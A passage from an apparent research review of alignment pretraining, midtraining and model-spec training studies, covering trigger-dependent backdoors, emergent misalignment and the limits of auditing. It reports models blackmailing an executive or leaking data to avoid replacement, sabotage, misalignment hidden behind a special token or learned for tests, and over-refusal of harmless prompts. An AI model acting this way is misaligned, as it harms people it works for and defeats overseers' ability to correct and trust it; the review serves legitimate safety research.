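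None of these studies tried to find this persona by comparing the model with its original version. The Activation Difference Lens would probably work poorly, because the facts were a small part of the data and the persona appears only with the right formatting. Comparing output scores might work better because it tolerated more dilution, but Kocher and colleagues never tested a mixture with as little as 3% narrow data.

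Evans sees some promise in activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. They can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also make up explanations. Evans thinks they may be able to recognise a backdoor while it is active, but is less hopeful that they could find a dormant one or work out its trigger.

### Verifying that nothing else changed

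Behavioural tests can miss large changes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned under ordinary conditions, compared with 22.3% when they instructed it to format its answers as Python code.

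Testing more answers doesn't solve this. If a model gives 3,000 independent answers without a fault, a developer can be about 95% confident that its fault rate is below 1 in 1,000, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But that estimate holds only for prompts like those in the test. The recipe model could pass with any number of prompts if none involved fish or the sea.

If developers keep the change in an adapter, they can compare files to confirm that every other parameter is identical. But this doesn't limit what the adapter does while it is attached, as emergent misalignment shows. Petrowitsch and colleagues add that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, so no detector can catch every backdoor.

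Their controls suggest a more modest test for safety training, though none of these studies ran it. A developer could train one adapter on refusals of harmful requests and a second on the same requests with some other kind of reply, then compare the two. Any trace that appeared in both would come from reading about harmful subjects, so traces found only in the first would be better evidence of what the model had learned about refusing.

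## Putting alignment data into pretraining

Comparing a model before and after training is much harder if a developer puts text about good behaviour into pretraining, where it mixes with everything else the model learns. Several groups have tried this since 2025, hoping to shape a model's dispositions more deeply than training at the end can. In small models, it had large effects on answers to multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act. OpenAI tried a version applied late in training on a larger model and found no consistent effect on its behaviour in conversations or simulated tasks.

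### What a model reads about AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or turn on them, from science fiction to safety research. A base model learns to continue such text, so when a developer sets it up as an AI assistant, it may act like the AIs in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested it by training models from scratch that differed only in what their training data said about AI.

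Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then about 50 billion more tokens in midtraining. The first model was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, which took out about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of these documents showed AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them making bad ones.

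Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. Each one described what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative. The researchers based them on 2,671 test questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question.

Each question offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, would always help with many different goals. Tice and colleagues asked each question in four formats, with the two actions in both orders. They also used 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety, and generated no documents for these questions.

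Before any post-training, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned documents. On the held-out textbook questions, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the second model had not just memorised answers. Filtering helped less, with rates of 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the held-out set. Misaligned documents raised the rate on the first set to 51% and left the held-out rate at 40%.

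The 45% score is close to the 50% a model would get by picking at random, or by always picking the first option, since every question appears in both orders. The model that scored 45% also had the strongest bias towards one position. It may simply not have learned any consistent way for an AI assistant to act, and the aligned documents may then have supplied one.

It is also unclear how far the lesson extends. The held-out questions have the same format as the others and cover similar subjects, such as deception and the pursuit of power. In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues replaced the synthetic documents with fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well, and the researchers say the main reason may be that the synthetic documents resembled the test.

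### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million sample conversations followed by roughly 260,000 preference pairs. Tice and colleagues also trained some versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only in an extra stage after midtraining, which had a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the main questions. For the last column, the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

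| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Web text with AI filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
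| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

With the system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents throughout chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. On the held-out questions, the rates were 7% and 31%.

Adding aligned documents late in training kept much of this benefit. With the system prompt, adding them only in midtraining gave 81% of the improvement from using them throughout [(33.5 − 13.8) / (33.5 − 9.3)]. Without the prompt, it gave 49%. Adding them in an extra stage after midtraining gave over 90% with or without the prompt, and took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as using them throughout.

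Documents added later in training had a larger effect on base models, but post-training also undid more of that effect. The model trained on aligned documents in midtraining went from 6% to 24% after post-training, while the one trained on them throughout went only from 9% to 13%. Training on them early may make the effect more lasting, but the difference could also be due to quantity, since the second model was trained on about eleven times as many synthetic tokens, some of them also in midtraining.

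Training on the documents made the models somewhat less capable. The average score across seven tests fell from 49% to 45% with the documents included throughout training, and to 47% with them added late. On a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55% when they were included throughout. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run per model, at about $35,000 each, so they can't tell how much of this is chance.

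Post-training was also a fairly weak comparison in this experiment. Its safety examples mostly concern people who misuse a model, whereas the test concerns AI systems that deceive their developers or seek power. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on two ordinary assistants of similar size that were not trained on their documents. With the system prompt, Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time and Olmo 3 13.3%. Olmo 3 was trained on roughly ten times as much text as their own model. The aligned documents therefore brought a lightly trained model to about the level that some ordinary assistants reach without them. The experiment doesn't test whether the documents would improve those assistants further.

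The model that read misaligned documents throughout behaved better after post-training than the model that read ordinary text (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier for post-training to correct when a model has learned it clearly. But models that read the same kind of document late ended up worse than the baseline. The improvement also began before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the model was still reading about misaligned AI. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up and have no clear explanation.

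Alignment pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of text that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking still caused emergent misalignment.

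Further training on harmless data did much less damage. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and misalignment stayed close to where post-training had left it. They had cited Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity as a reason to start in pretraining. But if the models were elastic, they should have drifted back towards their misalignment rates before post-training, and the model pretrained on ordinary text didn't move from about 35% towards 45% as expected. The benefit of ordinary post-training therefore lasted as well as the benefit of the aligned documents, which weakens one of the arguments for starting earlier.

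### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy was trained on aligned documents, one on misaligned documents, and one on neither. The researchers then trained all three on mathematics, coding and question answering, but left out safety training so that it could not mask the effect of the documents.

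On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models scored much better. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The pattern mostly did not hold in conversation. The researchers ran seven tests of behaviors such as deception, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the tests. The aligned-document model did better on the blackmail test, but the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents.

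The last group of tests gave models tasks, some of which included an incentive to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming problems. The three models' average results on these tasks did not differ significantly. OpenAI concludes that the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear after reasoning training. This conclusion fits the results from the conversations and tasks better than those from the questions, where some difference remained.

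The closest comparison in the earlier study is with the models that read synthetic documents only in midtraining.

| | Tice and colleagues, midtraining only | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 500 million tokens, mixed with 50 billion others | 340 million tokens, with nothing mixed in |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning, with no safety training |
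| Answers | Given directly | Given after reasoning |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, conversations and tasks |

The two studies don't contradict each other on the measure they share, since the documents changed answers in the same direction in both. OpenAI found little or no effect on realistic tasks, which Tice and colleagues mostly didn't test because their models were too weak. The OpenAI result weakens the case for inferring good conduct from good answers. A model can learn from thousands of stories that an AI facing a certain dilemma picks the honest option, but this may have little bearing on what it does when a program won't pass its tests.

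The OpenAI test doesn't show whether adding alignment documents earlier would work, because it added them only in the stage after pretraining. When Tice and colleagues tested models without a system prompt, the effect of aligned documents added at that stage survived post-training least well. OpenAI's researchers note that using different documents, using more of them, or adding them earlier might work better. They also warn that such training could make a model better at recognizing tests without improving its behavior.

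Oddly, in both studies, models trained on misaligned documents sometimes behaved better than models given no added documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on stories about alignment failures makes the subject more salient to a model, whichever choice the AI in the story makes. If so, some of the benefit of aligned documents may come from their subject rather than the good example they set.

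Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind the first study, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under commercial post-training. It now focuses on midtraining and early post-training, partly because developers told the group that they could adopt a midtraining stage more easily than a change that requires training a model from scratch.

### Rewriting harmful text, and when to start

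Another approach changes the pretraining data about harm instead of the data about AI. Maini and colleagues proposed it in 2025 and called it safety pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts. A language model rewrites harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and it turns the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The researchers also scatter a special tag through harmful text, so that the model being trained learns to predict the tag when its input or output is unsafe.

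SafeBeam uses the tag to generate replies cautiously. It keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. For example, if the tag's probabilities after four candidates were 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, SafeBeam would discard the last two.

Sam and colleagues asked when these changes should begin. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the altered text at the start for one model, after 20% of the tokens for another and after 60% for a third, using only safe text until then. The fourth model trained only on safe text. The researchers then gave all four ordinary assistant training that included refusals, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school arithmetic. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model at each stage. Ordinary sampling means choosing among the ten most likely tokens.

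| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After assistant training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on arithmetic | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised text added to harmful requests | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and a model that has seen the tag from the beginning has had the most training at predicting it. Ordinary sampling doesn't use those predictions, so its results depend on which words the model tends to write. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, and that very early safety text may teach it superficial rules. This hypothesis doesn't explain the last row, where SafeBeam did better with a later start.

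Measurements inside the models fit the distinction between recognising harm and avoiding it. A simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had seen the altered text from the start, especially with tags, but those models were usually not the safest under ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues' work on harmful openings showed the same gap.

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. Tice and colleagues likewise found that adding good examples worked better than filtering out bad ones. A model trained without any text about a danger may have little basis for recognising a request to cause it.

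The effect of timing was clearest after the arithmetic fine-tuning, which suggests that timing affects how well safe behaviour lasts. But a model that starts later also reads less of the altered text. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this text did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Their error bars appear to come from sampling the same models repeatedly, which would not measure how much a second pretraining run would differ.

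Safety pretraining can also produce over-refusal, at least in combination with some post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. Their own models refused between 14% and 17%. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training instead, its over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but attacks on it succeeded more often. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from post-training, which a developer can change relatively easily.

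### The last text before post-training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the very end of pretraining. They made six copies of a small Olmo 2 model trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, filtered web text, mathematics, educational text, writing about norms and values, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then used the same examples to train all six copies to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

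At that point the copies were almost indistinguishable. They were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. Then Lu and colleagues trained them further for helpfulness, with no attention to safety, and measured

E = refusal rate before − refusal rate after.

Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text, so the safety text reduced the loss by 8.2 points. The reduction was larger, at 10.8 points, when the later training was reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned that task equally well, so the copy trained on safety text was not simply harder to train.

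The order of the training text mattered a great deal. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same filtered web text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. Refusal later fell by an average of 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 36 points in the copy trained on it first. The protection doesn't seem to come from copying phrases, because the text about norms contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection.

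The safety text preserved a general readiness to refuse. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the copies' answers were. Like some of the weight edits that restore refusal, this method does little for a developer who wants the model to have better judgement.

The effect also shrinks as the final text becomes a smaller share of the model's training data. Protection was 9.1 points, on a slightly different set of prompts, when the 500 million tokens equalled 1% of the earlier pretraining. It was 3.0 points at 0.1%, with so much variation between runs that it might have been zero, and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. For a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, 1% would be tens of billions. This may be one reason OpenAI saw so little effect from 340 million tokens, although the company doesn't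 say how much text its model had already been trained on.

### Deeper dispositions or better answers?

Lu and colleagues found that safety text has to come last, which seems to conflict with the idea that values should come first. Minder and colleagues' experiment suggests that both can be true, because timing affects refusals and choices between values differently.

They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, the assistant they wanted to create reacts to the preceding text in line with a written set of values. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another trained on exactly the same comments, but only at the end. Because the number of comments is the same for both models, this is a cleaner test of timing than Tice and colleagues could make.

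Adding comments only at the end of pretraining was enough to make the model resist attacks on its refusals, and it worked slightly better for this purpose than spreading them throughout. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, only early comments helped. The model trained on comments from the start chose risky actions, such as hiding fabricated trial results, 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. In smaller models trained on less text, the gap was only about 4 points, so the advantage of starting early may grow with scale.

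The researchers then tried to break both kinds of behaviour. Deleting the refusal direction destroyed refusals in every model, but the models with early comments still made the best choices in the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. It also worsened choices in the dilemmas, though the models with early comments still made the best ones. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data restored nearly all of both behaviours.

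These are the strongest signs so far that pretraining can create a tendency deeper than refusal. The tendency appeared in situations outside the training data and remained after the refusals were gone. But it also depended on post-training. The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training replies were written in the same manner as the comments, and not with ordinary replies to the same requests.

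The evidence so far also consists of models' answers to questions, and a model that answers well would still need to be tested on how it acts. Minder and colleagues' models were too small to be tested as agents, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to two described actions. Tice and colleagues found that their documents barely changed models' scores on a general personality test, which is another reason to think the effect of such documents can be narrow.

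So pretraining data can shape lasting tendencies in how a model answers, but no experiment here shows that it shapes what a capable model does. No one has tested the idea under the conditions most favourable to it. That test would require adding alignment data early in pretraining to a model large enough to carry out long tasks, then applying heavy reinforcement learning, and few groups outside the large companies could pay for it.

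### Harder to inspect, slower to correct

A developer can remove an adapter but not the effect of documents spread through pretraining. Every later update builds on what the model learned from them, and the developer has no version from just before the change to go back to. A developer could train a second model without the documents and compare the two, as Tice and colleagues did, but that requires another full pretraining run.

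Even with two models to compare, current methods would probably reveal little. The Activation Difference Lens lost most of its signal when researchers mixed the special documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, and Tice and colleagues' models were trained on about a hundred times as much ordinary text as special documents. Documents added in a separate late stage are easier to study because researchers can compare the model before and after that stage.

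Ordinary testing can miss the effects too. Lu and colleagues' six copies did equally well on the same tests, but their tendency to refuse then fell by very different amounts. The researchers recommend that developers report what a model was last trained on along with its scores, so that anyone who trains it further knows what to expect.

Interviewing the model about its values is no more reliable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning ships' crews to trading voyages. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the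 two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so an auditor who relied on interviews would have judged them alike.

Midtraining can also hide a behaviour it appears to remove. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a follow-up to *Alignment Pretraining* by several of the same researchers, models learned in midtraining to associate misaligned behaviour with a special token. Fine-tuning on risky advice then had less effect on their ordinary behaviour. But when the researchers put the token in the system prompt, misalignment rose sharply, to roughly the level of models without this protection. A developer who knows about the token can test for this, but someone who receives only the finished model may not be able to.

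A lesson taught in pretraining may also be hard to correct. Suppose a developer's documents praise AI systems that always defer to the company using them, and the developer later finds that the model helps companies hide safety defects. The developer can't remove the documents without pretraining again. It would take less compute to finish with an extra stage of documents that teach the right lesson. Tice and colleagues' late documents moved base models a long way in both directions, with an extra stage that was only about 0.2% of training. But those models had been trained on ordinary text before that stage. Nobody in these studies tried to overwrite a lesson taught from the start of pretraining, and Minder and colleagues' results suggest that choices between values would be harder to overwrite than refusals.

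In exchange, developers get documents in plain language, which people can read, search and argue about before training starts. Nobody can do that with the numbers in an adapter. Tice and colleagues' collection ran to almost fifteen million documents, far too many to read in full, but a developer could check a sample and the instructions used to generate the documents. That would catch a bad lesson stated openly, but would be less likely to catch one that emerges only from many documents together, as Hitler's identity did from ninety harmless facts.

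## Teaching principles before behaviour

A sample reply shows a model what to do but is usually consistent with several reasons for doing it. A model that learns to refuse requests for forged payslips might have learned to avoid fraud, to avoid payslips, or to refuse whenever someone mentions wages. In 2026 several groups tried to influence what a model learns by teaching it the reasons for good behaviour, often before showing it any examples. Some of the effects were large, and one of the largest came from training with adapters.

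### One set of examples, two lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) start from a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. They generate varied documents that discuss the spec and train the model on them before fine-tuning it on sample conversations that follow the spec. The documents should teach the model what the spec requires and why, and the conversations should teach it to act accordingly.

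Li and colleagues demonstrated the idea with sample conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from valuing American things, or just from a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec around affordability and another around America. For each spec, they trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The affordability model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

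Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and found a less dependable effect. Documents in praise of America might make a model more pro-American whatever training follows. The more interesting claim is that they change what the model learns from the cheese. To isolate this, Baines and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed a trait T and computed

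T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model picks the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with cheese only, 60% with documents only and 80% with both. The result is 80 − 55 − 60 + 50 = 15 points, the amount by which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the two separate effects. Of the twelve results, one for each of six models on each of two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. The result for Llama, the model in the original experiment, was 16 points for America and −4 for affordability. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and scoring code and trained each model only once, so the replication may have missed some real effects.

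### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem that Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* had described in 2025. In that paper's best-known test, a model manages the email of a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon, and that the same executive is having an affair. The scenario leaves the model no honest way to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and most of the sixteen models tested did so in at least some runs.

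In Li and colleagues' version, an email agent that may soon be replaced can leak company data or put an employee in danger to avoid being replaced. Their spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should be wary of thinking that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending. The sample conversations were single exchanges without tools, so they looked unlike the test. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

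| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor sample conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Sample conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then sample conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues ran their own tests on the released models and got similar rates of 67%, 48% and 3% for Qwen2.5, and 51%, 14% and 11% for Qwen3. The documents therefore made a very large difference to Qwen2.5. But most of the improvement in Qwen3 came from the conversations, and the documents added only three to seven points.

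With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 also needed only about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a similar result. Qwen3, which was trained on conversations with written reasoning, needed about a tenth as many. But when Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 up to 80,000 of these conversations, its result came close to zero with or without the documents. A harder test would be needed to show whether the documents still help after a lot of reasoning training.

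Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a spec comes from the reasons it gives. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations, and one added more detailed rules of about the same total length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which the model reinterprets its safety policy to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Reasons seem to help a model apply its rules honestly, but part of the benefit comes from giving it more guidance of either kind.

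### Deeper alignment through an adapter

The document stage for the Qwen models used LoRA. Baines and colleagues reused the adapter that Li and colleagues had released for that stage, and followed Li and colleagues' recipe for training further adapters. A method intended to deepen alignment relied on the kind of low-rank update often called shallow, yet it changed what the models did in a setting far from their sample conversations. Emergent misalignment had already shown that an adapter can produce bad conduct across a wide range of settings, and this experiment suggests that the same is true of good conduct. It doesn't show that a tiny adapter would be enough, because an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model can itself have hundreds of millions of parameters.

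These Qwen models, which gave the best safety result, had also been through post-training before they were trained on the documents. The method normally comes before any assistant training, but one of the authors explained in the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the group wanted to know whether it could improve production models. Developers could therefore try it without retraining a model from the base. But a commenter in the same discussion argued that the order matters, because a model that already has a sense of itself might learn from the documents which traits its developers want to see and pretend to have them, whereas a base model has no such identity to protect.

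Baines and colleagues tested how robust the training was by replacing some of the sample conversations with ones that violate the spec. Replacing 2% of them raised misalignment in Qwen2.5 from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% raised it to 67%, the same as before any of this training. Without the documents, replacing 2% raised it from 44% to 65%, so the documents gave partial protection. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations violated the spec.

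Replacing the adapter with a larger update did not fix this weakness. In the shipping charter experiments, Baines and colleagues trained all the parameters on the documents, but they could still override the charter using only LoRA and a small share of conflicting examples.

Those experiments also suggest that principles work better with examples. The documents covered seven clauses of the charter, but the later fine-tuning demonstrated only five of them. Training on the documents instead of unrelated text raised adherence to the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

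Learning the principles did not ensure that a model acted on them either. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that did reason in writing often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from the documents word for word, and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

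### Practising for the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic dealt with blackmail by its own models. They think the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In their account, when the model was running a company's email, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports one part of the liability argument, that older tendencies decide what a model does in situations that safety training didn't cover.

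An obvious remedy was to train the model on scenarios like those in the tests. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the assistant acts well | 30 million | 15% |
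| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with fuller reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get fuller reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues told the model that wrote the replies to be open about its uncertainty, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in every example, with or without the fuller reasoning, so the drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that a model learns from the reasons as well as the actions. However, the instructions may also have changed something other than the reasons, such as which honest alternative the assistant chose.

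Training on test-like scenarios improved the model's results on the test but did not reduce misconduct in held-out automated audits, which look for many kinds of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic saw something similar in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like scenarios.

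The advice data differed more from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only answers. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much capacity automated defences should be able to cut off without human approval. The assistant discusses an earlier blackout and suggests different levels of approval for different actions, but leaves the exact threshold to the people responsible for the grid. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and produced the model with the best overall score in the automated audit.

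The quality of the advice in the training data mattered far more than its being about ethics. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the 22% of the model without the training.

### The constitution and stories about good AI

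Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. Training on a collection of over 300 million tokens, including some fiction, cut the blackmail rate from more than 60% to 25%. Training on a large collection with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65% to 19%.

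Adding about 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation, and the narration described its thoughts, how it set boundaries and how it stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

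The advice data look far more efficient than the documents, but the two results aren't directly comparable because one set of experiments mostly began with a finished assistant and averaged three tests, while the other began with a base model and measured only blackmail. The two kinds of data may also have different effects. When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, models learned the facts in the constitution less well. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had not merely memorised it. Yet they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

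To see which benefits lasted, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. One had previously received only general fine-tuning. The other three had been trained first on the constitution documents, then on general conversations, good responses to harmful requests, or questions about the model's own values. The benefits of the documents and the good conversations persisted in the misconduct tests, in questions about the constitution and in a light version of the automated audit.

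This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was also training the models to be harmless, and even the version that was never trained on the documents became better behaved. The experiment shows that the documents add something to good safety training, but it doesn't show whether their effect would survive heavy training for another purpose. OpenAI tested different documents and found that little of their benefit remained after reasoning training with no safety component.

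More varied training also helped, even without extra reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took chats containing harmful requests and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the request. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these chats further improved results on the misconduct tests by a small but significant amount. This fits their view that Claude 4's safety training had covered too few kinds of situation.

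### Traits for Gemini, compassion for animals

Two other studies show how hard it is to turn a principle into behaviour. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, by McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind (June 2026), describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits. They trained it on documents in which Gemini has the traits and conversations in which the assistant displays them. They then tested the models in four unfamiliar settings: playing a therapist whose client tries to get them to endorse delusions, facing pressure to break rules to reach a target, facing a threat to their autonomy, and facing an auditor that adapts its approach over five turns.

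The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, mildly on some and significantly on others. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. But early models trained on the documents could list the desired values long before they reliably acted on them.

The training also taught some unwanted habits. The team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. The model then began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask whether or not the request was vague. Over-refusal may arise in a similar way.

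The team spent many weeks getting the documents to work and generally did not test its changes one at a time, so the study doesn't show which changes mattered. Some early models also lost basic abilities, which can distort a safety test because a model that can no longer use its tools may appear to be refusing to do harm.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (April 2026) tested whether a value lasts better when a model learns it from documents than from sample answers. They chose concern for animals partly because ordinary safety training includes little about it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained a Llama 3.1 assistant with LoRA on about 2,500 examples of either kind. The documents described concern for welfare as something that competent institutions practise and that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop, but did not tell the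 model to care about animals. The test had 26 questions about situations involving animals, and another model graded the answers.

| Later training on unrelated conversations | Learned from documents | Learned from sample answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on the documents gave a large advantage at first, but unrelated training later removed most of it. The later training used an adapter of half the rank, so even a smaller update could undo what the model had learned. The last part of the gap closed because the other model improved, not because the document-trained model got worse. Training on unrelated conversations can apparently raise scores on this test by making a model better at answering questions, so it is hard to tell how much concern for animals remained.

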